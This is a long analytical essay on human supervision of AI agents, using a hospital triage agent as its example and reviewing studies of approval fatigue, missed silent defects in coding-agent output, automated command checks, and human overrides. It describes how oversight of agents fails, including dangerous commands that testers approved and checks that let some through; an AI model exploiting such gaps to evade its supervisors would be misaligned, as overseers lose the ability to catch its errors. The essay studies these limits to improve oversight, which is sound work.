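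Under the divided design, the professionals' sense of control did not match their actual control. They said that being able to overrule the agent gave them control, but most had trouble following its actions, and some left it alone without checking. One of the experts consulted by Verhagen and colleagues drew a distinction that applies here. An operator with the ability and authority to step in is strictly speaking in control, but her control may not be meaningful if she doesn't realise that a decision is morally sensitive.

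Under the supervision-only design, the professionals may have judged their influence correctly. Each preference on the questionnaire changed a patient's score so little that a single preference would not have changed the level of care any patient qualified for. It could have mattered only when patients competed for the same bed.

For a rule this simple, a hospital could check how much control a supervisor has without asking how she feels. It could change one of her answers, rerun the same 16 patients and count how many end up in a different place. If none do, better explanations might make her feel more in control of the agent than she is.

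## Whether someone who decides nothing can supervise well

Suppose the hospital runs this check and finds that the nurse's answers do change where patients go. Her influence helps patients only if she notices that the rule is going wrong and can tell what to change. For that she needs good judgement about triage and a grasp of what is happening in the unit. Nurses get both from placing patients all day, and may lose them if they only watch an agent do it.

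### What people lose when they stop doing the task

Designers often automate the routine part of a job and count on operators to step in when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the routine work had kept operators in practice and in touch with the situation. As the automation improves, they get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is now happening to people who oversee AI agents.

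Supervisors probably lose awareness of the situation faster than they lose skill. A nurse supervising an agent may lose count of the beds within ten minutes, and after a year she may also have become worse at judging who needs intensive care. If she has to take over from the agent, she needs the current facts and good judgement at once. If she only revises its instructions between rounds, she has time to catch up on the facts but still needs the judgement.

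Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness, meaning they perceived and understood less of what was going on, took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working things out to passively taking in what the system showed them. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people kept, which counts in favour of the advisory design.

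In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave 30 people a control task and varied which parts of it the computer did. The automation failed several times, and people recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But when the computer chose between the options, they had a lighter workload and better situation awareness. So losing decisions did not by itself make people lose track of the task, at least while they still had other parts of it to do, which a supervisor who only watches does not have.

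Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on what happens as a system takes over more of a task. Routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear once the system went from analysing information to selecting actions. By that standard, even the advisory triage agent may have gone too far, because it recommended a type of care for each patient instead of showing only the survival statistics.

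Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings reveal much about complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts, so a designer can't deduce from experiments how people will perform in them. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. In 2020 they questioned whether the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure appears in complex work at all. Wickens, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, had already answered similar criticism in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

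Driving is a real task in which millions of people now supervise automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that the findings there are also mixed overall, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

The out-of-the-loop problem is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the work. An emergency unit with changing staff, beds and patients looks more like the complex settings Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind than like a laboratory navigation task, so applying a number from these experiments to triage would be a mistake. It's also unclear how well the findings apply to AI agents, whose mistakes can look like finished work.

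### Mistakes that look like finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch such mistakes. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code straight into the file. The code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic tests fail in two, and contained what the researchers call a silent defect, an error that the tests didn't catch, in the other two. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

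They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. One of the 72 tasks had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second half of the session, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.22) than when they had not (3.94).

In most cases, the participants did at least one check of the agent's work beyond the compulsory tests, but many of those checks could not have revealed the problem.

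| How far participants got with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which makes 28.

In one task, the program had to add up a club member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the mistake, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Even a sensible test, such as one with a cancelled charge, would miss it. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would expose it, because the program would return 50 instead of zero. But a supervisor would run that test only if they already suspected that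 something might be wrong with refunds.

Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they support Bainbridge's claim that supervising a task well takes some of the skill needed to do it.

The participants had far more power than the triage supervisors, since they could change anything the agent wrote and they decided when a solution was ready. They still missed most of the silent defects, so being able to override an agent is not enough to supervise it well. But nobody in the experiment wrote the code without the agent, and people also overlook mistakes in their own code, so the study can't show how much of the failure came from leaving the choices to the agent.

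The 39% figure is also specific to these defects. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the task about charges but only 8% in another task. The tasks had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### How developers check agents at work

People don't seem to check everything thoroughly, even when the stakes are real. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the developers used coding agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

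These developers mostly supervised the agent before and after it worked. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, although they could have stopped it at any time. One developer who caught an agent going wrong couldn't correct it midway and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In practice, people who can override an agent may supervise it much as people who can't do, except that they can still reject the result.

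Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could skip watching the agents work partly because they gave them small tasks. This makes their experience a poor guide to agents that work for hours. After a long task, the person has far more to review and has taken no part in producing it.

Developers felt distant from the code even on small tasks. One called their understanding of it "very surface level" and described spending a long time on a change as small as a font size because, in effect, someone else had written the program. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. The out-of-the-loop research gives reason to expect this kind of trouble, although here it affected experienced people who had mostly kept their skills but didn't know the particular program.

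They coped by using shortcuts. Many reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right, a check that would have missed every silent defect in the programming experiment. They skimmed summaries and explanations for signs of trouble. They also tended to trust the agent when working in areas they didn't know, where they were least able to tell whether that trust was justified. One had released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier, and said that every line "looked legit".

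One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the others' shortcuts as a necessary response to agents that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. That is persuasive for a prototype, where mistakes do little harm. Whether the shortcuts are good enough for more important work depends on how many errors they let through, which can't be measured through interviews.

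### Approval fatigue

A designer could try to solve the problem by making the agent ask for approval before every action. This risks approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. In each session, the company replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

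Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, since each harmless request gives people a reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. The check let the other 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Using both the check and a tester's approval would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

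There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to support its decision to replace most approval requests with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

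People do better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Some of the commands would send the user's passwords to a stranger. Over about 409,000 decisions, players missed roughly one threat in three, compared with six in seven in Anthropic's test. The game wasn't a controlled study, and its threats differed from those in Anthropic's test, so the two results are hard to compare exactly. But the gap is large, and an obvious difference is that the whole point of the game was to look for threats, whereas a supervisor whose agent is nearly always right has little reason to expect one.

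Supervisors may also do better when they have a view on the decision. Claude Code users who approved 97% of individual actions rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan sets out what the agent is going to do and why, and the user usually knows what she wants from it. A single command gives her much less to judge. This is encouraging for prior control, because agreeing on a plan settles things in advance. It also suggests that people may make more real decisions when asked about fewer, larger matters than when asked about every step.

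As they gain experience, many users seem to partly replace approving an agent's actions with interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

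Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that users were actively monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. The interruptions only partly support this. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which looks like supervision. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But the figures don't measure how often people should have stepped in. A user who interrupted 9% of turns and missed every serious mistake would look as attentive as one who interrupted equally often and caught them.

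### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that inattention is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving steps, judging results and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces more than she can read, so she relies on quick impressions. She also has fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives or doubt what she sees, so she gets worse at all three. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire these skills.

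They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions, so if those people have stopped paying attention, their approval of one agent's mistakes could train the next agent to repeat them.

The evidence for the slow decline is thinner than the evidence for inattention. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to help them think or write, such as a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions. They call that evidence initial, and it doesn't show that people who supervise an agent for a year become worse supervisors, although it would be surprising if a nurse who never placed a patient stayed as good at it. Their more direct evidence about people overseeing agents includes the interview study with developers, which Passi also helped to write, so the two papers aren't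 fully independent.

The programming experiment partly tests whether regular use of agents quickly wears down people's ability to check them. If it does, participants who often delegated work to agents should have missed more silent defects than the others, but they did neither better nor worse. But the experiment measured 36 people on one occasion, so it could easily have failed to detect a gradual decline.

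Participants improved during the session. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. After that, more of their checks addressed something that could have gone wrong, and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this. Anthropic's testers, who approved one request after another, seem to have got worse as they went along. Supervising may therefore improve or weaken a supervisor depending on whether she finds out what she missed, which a triage supervisor often doesn't.

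Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at the points that matter and build displays that help them regain their overview. They want employers to move staff between roles, keep up their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue. These proposals draw on research into older kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them.

To keep up their skills, hospital nurses would probably have to go on placing patients themselves for part of each week. If supervisors stay competent only by regularly making the decisions, the hospital has to run one of the other designs alongside the supervision-only design. Until now, the agent's supervisors have all learned triage by doing it. A hospital that gave every decision to agents could rely on that experience for some years, but would then need another way for supervisors to gain it.

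### Five agents and one supervisor

Even an alert and skilled supervisor can review only a limited number of decisions. If five agents each make one decision a minute, they make 300 an hour in total. A supervisor who needs 40 seconds to review each decision can review at most 90 an hour, or 30%, working without breaks.

Share of errors caught = share of decisions reviewed × share of errors that a review catches

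Suppose a review catches 39% of errors, the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects. She then catches 0.30 × 0.39, or about 12% of all errors. With ten agents, she would catch about 6%.

Applying the 39% to her is generous, because the programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they resolved a silent defect. At that pace she could review between five and six decisions an hour, less than 2% of the total. If she kept to 40 seconds per decision and caught only 13.6% of the errors she reviewed, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, she would catch about 4% of all errors.

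These numbers matter most when the supervisor is supposed to stop individual mistakes. If her job is to improve the agents' instructions, she doesn't need to catch every error, just enough of them to notice that a rule is wrong. Take again a flaw that spoils one decision in 50, which here means about six bad decisions an hour. Each decision she reviews has a 2% chance of being one of these and a 39% chance of being caught if it is. Her chance of catching at least one in an hour is

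1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.39)⁹⁰ ≈ 51%

After three hours it is about 88%. By then the agents have made about 18 bad decisions. This is much better than you would expect from the 12%, and it may be acceptable if she is working on a manager's mail.

However, the calculation assumes that each miss is independent, like overlooking one typing error among many. The programmers often missed a defect because they had never thought of the relevant risk. A supervisor who has not thought about refunds will probably pass the ninetieth faulty balance as readily as the first, so reviewing more decisions adds very little protection against that kind of mistake.

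### Pointing supervisors to the right cases

Defenders of supervision can answer that automatic tests and alarms can pick out suspicious decisions, so nobody has to review decisions at random. Suppose a check flags 30 of the 300 decisions, and those 30 contain 80% of the errors. The supervisor now has two minutes for each. Even if she still catches only 39% of the errors in those 30, she catches 31% of all errors, more than two and a half times as many as before.

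Some evidence supports this. In the programming experiment, participants readily dealt with errors that made the tests fail. These errors were hard to ignore, since a comment explained what was wrong and participants couldn't move on until the tests passed, but a good alarm should make errors hard to ignore. Anthropic's automated check also recognised most of the dangerous commands that people approved, and did so equally well however long the session had lasted.

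An agent can itself alert its supervisor to a possible problem by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. If Claude Code asks at the right moments, the supervisor can focus their limited attention where it is least sure, but Anthropic acknowledges that its timing may be wrong. Claude Code may also be confident about something it has got wrong, in which case it won't ask at all.

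When no alarm goes off, people can assume that nothing is wrong. The developers treated passing tests as proof, and one of the programmers in the experiment did the same with the silent defects. An alarm that catches most errors can thus make people less likely to catch the rest, and a supervisor who looks only at flagged cases will never see them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic's check still let 11% of the harmful commands through.

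Seeing the agent fail does not seem to keep people alert for long, either. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people had the tasks in the second order. Overall, participants were about equally likely to fix a silent defect before and after seeing the agent fail.

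Alarms also catch only the problems someone thought of in advance. A hospital could easily program one to go off when the agent sends a severely ill patient to the ward while intensive-care beds are free. It would be much less likely to program one for the man who had always refused ventilators. To find him, somebody has to look at cases that nothing has marked as unusual.

After handling the flagged cases, the supervisor could spend part of each hour on a few unflagged ones chosen at random, with enough time to read the file and perhaps speak to the family. She would catch only a small share of the errors, but she might discover a kind that no alarm covers and have an alarm built for it. This fits the supervision-only design better than trying to follow everything the agent does, which in the triage study mostly left people overwhelmed and unmotivated.

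A hospital that relies on supervisors could also measure how many errors they catch. Dissanayake and colleagues did this by planting known errors, as did Anthropic. A hospital could plant errors in the care of simulated patients at different times of the shift, and tell each supervisor afterwards which errors she missed. If she caught one in eight, the hospital would know not to rely on her as a safeguard, however confident she felt.

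## Whether keeping human decisions improves results

A supervisor who can override an agent may correct its errors, but she may also reverse decisions it got right. She improves results only if she corrects errors more often than she reverses good decisions. A hospital that keeps a supervisor who catches only one error in eight could therefore get worse results than it would without her.

### What an override adds

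Suppose each decision has two options, such as intensive care or the ward, and one of them is right. Letting a person override the agent changes the share of right decisions by

Net gain = e·d − (1 − e)·f

Here e is the agent's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the person changes to wrong ones.

If an agent is wrong 5% of the time, and a nurse corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions, her overrides lower accuracy by 0.85 percentage points. In 10,000 decisions, the agent makes 500 errors. She corrects 200 of them but wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which leaves 85 more errors than the agent would have made alone. With this agent and the same correction rate, she improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrides less than about 2.1% of its correct decisions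 (0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.95).

A better agent leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. If the agent were wrong 20% of the time, she could spoil up to 10% of its correct decisions before her overrides did more harm than good. If it were wrong 1% of the time, she could spoil only about 0.4%. She may also correct a smaller share of a good agent's errors, because those that remain are likely to be hard for people too. If she responds by never overriding the agent, her power to override neither harms nor improves the results.

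People can spoil far more than 3%. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or deceptive with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right only 76% of the time. By the formula, they must have rejected at least 16% of the model's correct judgements, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Telling them how accurate and how confident the model was did not make the combination better than the model alone. The participants received advice from the model rather than overriding its decisions, but the formula still applies because it depends only on how often the final decision differs from the agent's.

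Raising d without raising f is difficult. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system they knew was usually right, and calls giving them meaningful help non-trivial. For example, a warning that makes the nurse more suspicious may lead her to reverse more decisions of both kinds.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example, the nurse corrects 200 errors and introduces 285, so her override still reduces total harm if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true if she mostly keeps severely ill patients off the ward and her errors are mostly giving patients beds they don't need. When beds are short, though, giving one patient an unneeded bed may leave another without one.

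Average results can also obscure rare, serious mistakes. A manager who makes more of her agent's replies worse than better may still be worth keeping as a supervisor if she once stops it from sending a client's medical file to a stranger. It's hard to test whether she would, because if such a mistake occurs once in 100,000 decisions, an experiment with a few thousand will probably not include one, and so can't measure how often people catch it.

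Delay is also missing. If the nurse checks every decision before it takes effect, patients have to wait even when she leaves their care unchanged.

### People and AI compared with either alone

According to *Humanwashing* (2026), claims that a human in the loop improves performance are so common online that they dominate AI-generated search summaries on the subject. It contrasts these claims with the largest review of the evidence, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together.

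On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' g = −0.23, a small effect), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. So AI usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would usually have produced better results still.

The average covers large differences between tasks. The combination outperformed both people and the AI working alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

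Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, the difference must come from how people used its advice. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, they had to correct at least 63% of its errors. With the reviews, they changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, an override becomes less useful once the agent is better than a hospital's nurses and they can no longer tell which of its decisions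 are wrong, which is also when the hospital might most want one.

The review compares each combination with the better of the human and the AI working alone, but researchers can't tell which is better until they have measured both. A hospital that has never tested its agent against its nurses doesn't know which to leave in charge, so a combination that reliably beats the nurses may be a sensible choice until the hospital runs that test.

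The experiments also predate the AI agents that people supervise today. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, so the review is mostly about the advisory design. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be anything from a loss to a large gain. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. Results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than for decisions, but a triage agent mostly chooses between fixed options.

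### Advising against guiding

A more recent classroom experiment comes closer to comparing the advisory and supervision-only designs. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed the stock of a product, choosing how much to order in each period. They earned a margin on every unit sold and paid to store what was left over. Orders could take time to arrive, and in one of the three games some never arrived.

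A standard stock-control formula recommended an order each time. In one mode, the participant saw this recommendation and chose the order. In another, a large language model used the formula's recommendation to propose an order and gave reasons for it, and the participant made the final choice. In the third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers assigned each participant one game in each mode, and also ran the formula and the model without people.

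| Who decided | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Model with guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model alone | 0.482 |
| Person advised by the model | 0.534 |

People did best when they made the decisions themselves with the model's advice, performing significantly better than both the model alone and people who could only guide it.

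The guidance mode fairly tests something the triage study left out. Participants could not change an order, but they could revise their instructions several times during the game, in their own words instead of through a questionnaire. The model scored 0.464 with their guidance and 0.482 without it. The difference is within the margins of error, so the guidance may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

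The participants knew things the model missed. When orders went missing, the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model didn't always account for this, and people who had the final say ordered more than it proposed. They also ordered fewer blazers than it suggested in summer and more towards autumn. Participants in the guidance mode wrote to the model about demand and the seasons too. Perhaps their guidance helped less because they had to wait for the next pause and then rely on the model to turn a general remark into the right number. Baek and colleagues warn that the result depends on the technology, and that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap.

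A higher average doesn't prove that anyone did better than both they and the model could have done alone. Weak players may simply have copied the model while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game in two modes, so the researchers couldn't check this person by person, but they proved that the share of people who gained must be at least

the largest value, over all scores t, of (share who would score t or less without combining − share who score t or less together)

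A person's score "without combining" is the better of what the person and the model would each have scored alone. Suppose 80% of people would have scored 0.5 or less without combining, but only 45% did when combined with the model. Then at least 35% must have gained from combining. In the three games, this lower bound was about 60%, 30% and 36%.

Many people therefore added something of their own. Others evidently made the results worse, because the average gain on this stricter test was clearly above zero in only one game. In the blazer game, where the model did well alone, the estimate was slightly negative. This fits the pattern in the older experiments, except that people and the model were close to equal here, so both could contribute.

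### Drones and search parties

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested people under more time pressure than stock ordering involves. In five-minute missions, 41 participants worked with four simulated drones to find soldiers, label each one as friendly, enemy or neutral, and choose a road without enemies for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and found most targets. When they labelled targets, they were right about 92% of the time.

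Everyone worked at four levels of autonomy, in varying order. At the manual level, they labelled each target themselves. At the advice level, a drone suggested a label, but they had to select it. At the consent level, the drone filled in the label and they confirmed or changed it. At the veto level, the drone labelled and filed the target, and they could reopen the file and change the label.

| Level | Targets correct | Workload score | Wrong roads chosen |
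|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

People were more accurate, less stressed and less burdened at the consent and veto levels than at the other two. Advice hardly helped. One participant explained that they still had to check each picture, so it "still feels like manual".

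Rebensky and colleagues favour consent over veto because people left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level, and some disliked merely reviewing. Their preference is reasonable, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two levels, and the road-choice result depended on a handful of mistakes. Each mission also had only about two dozen targets to confirm, which favoured consent by leaving little room for approval fatigue.

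The experiment doesn't show whether the people were needed. The researchers didn't test any level at which a person couldn't correct the drones, because they expected people to keep supervising such systems for the foreseeable future. On their own, the drones would have labelled 22 targets correctly. That is 92% of the 24 they found, which would beat every team, but only 85% of 26 if the two they flew past are counted. The published description gives both 24 and 26 as the number of targets in a mission, so even this rough comparison is inconclusive.

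Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, also varied who controlled the level of autonomy. They gave a supervisor 200 simulated searchers, who had ten minutes to find five people lost in the wilderness. The searchers could sweep the whole area on their own or search closely around a clue. In some trials the searchers decided when to switch, in others the supervisor decided, and in the rest either could. In every trial, a person examined whatever the searchers found and decided whether it was a real clue.

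In the first experiment, which had 12 participants, the main result was the chance of finding the missing people, and it made no difference who decided. The researchers then made the searchers slower and worse at spotting things, and ran a second experiment with 18 participants. This time, joint control gave the best chance of success, about 57%, and control by the searchers alone gave the worst. Teams found about the same number of people under joint control as under the supervisor's control.

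The searchers covered almost 90% of the ground when left to themselves, but did not concentrate on the likely places. When the supervisor alone controlled them, they stood idle 18% of the time because the supervisor was too overloaded to give them orders. Under joint control, they carried on by themselves until the supervisor redirected them. Supervisors sometimes wasted this advantage by sending searchers a long way when others were closer.

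The design of the second experiment favoured human input, because the changes made the searchers' own simple strategy less likely to succeed. The result is evidence that people help when agents search crudely, but today's agents may not need that help. The finding about idle searchers will probably hold for longer, because it depends on how much attention one person has.

### Who should hand work to whom

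In the divided design, someone or something has to decide which cases the person gets. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people and an AI in this role. The task was to classify 100 photographs, each with ten possible answers. Working alone, the AI, an image classifier, was right on 77.0% of them, and people were right on 71.7%. When people could hand any photograph to the AI, accuracy was 74.0%, lower than the AI's accuracy alone. When the AI handed photographs to people, accuracy rose to 87.0%.

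The AI attached to each of its answers a probability of being right, and when this was lower than people's average accuracy, the person's answer counted instead. The rule worked because the probabilities were accurate on average. Their mean was 76.9%, and the AI was right 77% of the time. Nearly all of the 146 pairs did better than the AI alone, even those with people who were poor at the task, and only three did worse.

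The override formula explains why this works so well. Suppose the same agent, which is wrong 5% of the time, passes a tenth of its decisions to the nurse, including 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 decisions she gets 100, and 40 of those are errors. If she corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 3% of the 60 correct decisions, she fixes 16 and spoils about two. Accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.85 when she could overrule any decision. The result improves because she now sees the cases where a second opinion is most likely to help, even though she is no better at the work than before.

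People delegated badly because they misjudged what they knew. Among easy photographs, they delegated less often the easier the photograph was, but among hard ones they delegated almost at random. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues explained a good rule to one group, to delegate unless completely certain, and enforced it automatically for another. Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with letting people delegate as they liked, but the result was still not significantly better than the AI alone. People followed the rule willingly, so distrust of the AI wasn't the problem.

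This is discouraging for teams in which the person chooses which cases to delegate, as participants in the second triage experiment did. It is more encouraging for teams in which the agent divides the work by confidence, provided its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, but that rule doesn't identify the moral decisions. The researchers also simulated the AI's delegation afterwards, using answers from people who had classified all 100 photographs. People given only the hard photographs might concentrate better or tire sooner.

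### When people prefer the machine to allocate the work

People often give up money to keep a decision, so they might resent a machine that tells them what to do. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) expected people to be happiest with a share of the authority. They had 24 participants fetch and assemble Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. Either the participant allocated all the tasks, the participant chose only their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest, or the robot allocated everything.

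The robot planned much faster than the participants and somewhat better. When the robot allocated all the work, planning took 30 seconds and assembly took 520 seconds, or about nine minutes in total. When the participant allocated it, planning took 315 seconds and assembly took 582 seconds, or about 15 minutes in total. When they shared the allocation, the whole job took about 11 minutes. Participants who had a say in the allocation gave themselves over a tenth more work than the robot would have given them.

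Participants preferred the robot to be in charge, and were more willing to work with it again if it allocated all the tasks than if they shared the allocation with it or did it themselves. One called planning for three "a headache". But another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it.

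This result is evidence against the claim that people always want to decide. It conflicts less with the triage study than it first seems to, because the participants gave up only the planning and still built the kits themselves, whereas the triage supervisors could only watch. Nobody's health depended on how the kit-building tasks were assigned, either. Most participants were recruited around a campus for a short session, and a foreman who had planned the work for 20 years might have felt differently.

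People may also have liked the robot's plan partly because a robot made it. In a follow-up experiment, a human colleague appeared to do the planning, but the same software did it. The work again went faster when the participant didn't allocate it, but people's ratings of the arrangements now differed on only two questions, about satisfaction with the team and whether it had worked as fast as possible. Gombolay and colleagues found that having authority raised people's opinion of a robot more than it raised their opinion of a person, whom they already expected to be able to plan.

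Hospital staff may welcome an agent that works out the rota or decides who sees which patient next, especially if they can overrule it, but that doesn't mean they would welcome one that also decides who gets the last bed.

### Where human decisions help

Together, the experiments suggest that human decisions improve results when the person is at least about as good as the agent, knows something the agent has missed, and has time to act on it. Examples are stock control with missing orders and recognising birds. Human decisions make results worse when the agent is clearly more accurate and people can't tell which of its answers are wrong, as in detecting fake reviews and deception, or when the task is mainly calculation under time pressure, such as scheduling a team.

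A single job may include both kinds of task. A nurse may add nothing by checking the agent's calculation of a patient's chance of survival, but a great deal by asking the family whether the patient wants a ventilator. This favours the divided design in principle, but the evidence for it is indirect. Baek and colleagues compared advice with guidance and did not divide the orders between people and the model. Fügener and colleagues did divide the work, but it involved photographs, with only a small payment at stake. The triage study tested all three designs but did not report patient outcomes.

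Its simulation could have supplied the missing comparison. A hospital could run the same patients through each design, with enough staff to average out differences between staff members, and count how many patients survive. The comparison would need to include one design where a supervisor can override the agent and one where the agent has no supervisor, to show whether the supervisor improved survival.

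Even this would not settle the moral decisions. Every experiment that measured accuracy or profit had a fact to score each decision against, such as the bird's species or the money an order made or lost. When two patients with the same chance of survival need one bed, no such fact determines who should have it, so e, d and f have no values. The number of survivors would be the same whichever patient the nurse chose. The hospital could check whether her choices followed its guidelines or matched an ethics committee's, but that would measure agreement, and the hospital would first have to decide whose judgement the nurse and the agent should agree with.

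## Who is responsible for decisions the supervisor did not make

Suppose the retired teacher dies on the ward, and the ethics committee concludes that he should have had an intensive-care bed. Programmers wrote the rule that sent him to the ward, the hospital chose to use it, and the doctor's answers to the questionnaire lowered his score. The doctor watched the agent assign him to the ward and could not stop it. His family wants to know who is responsible for the decision.

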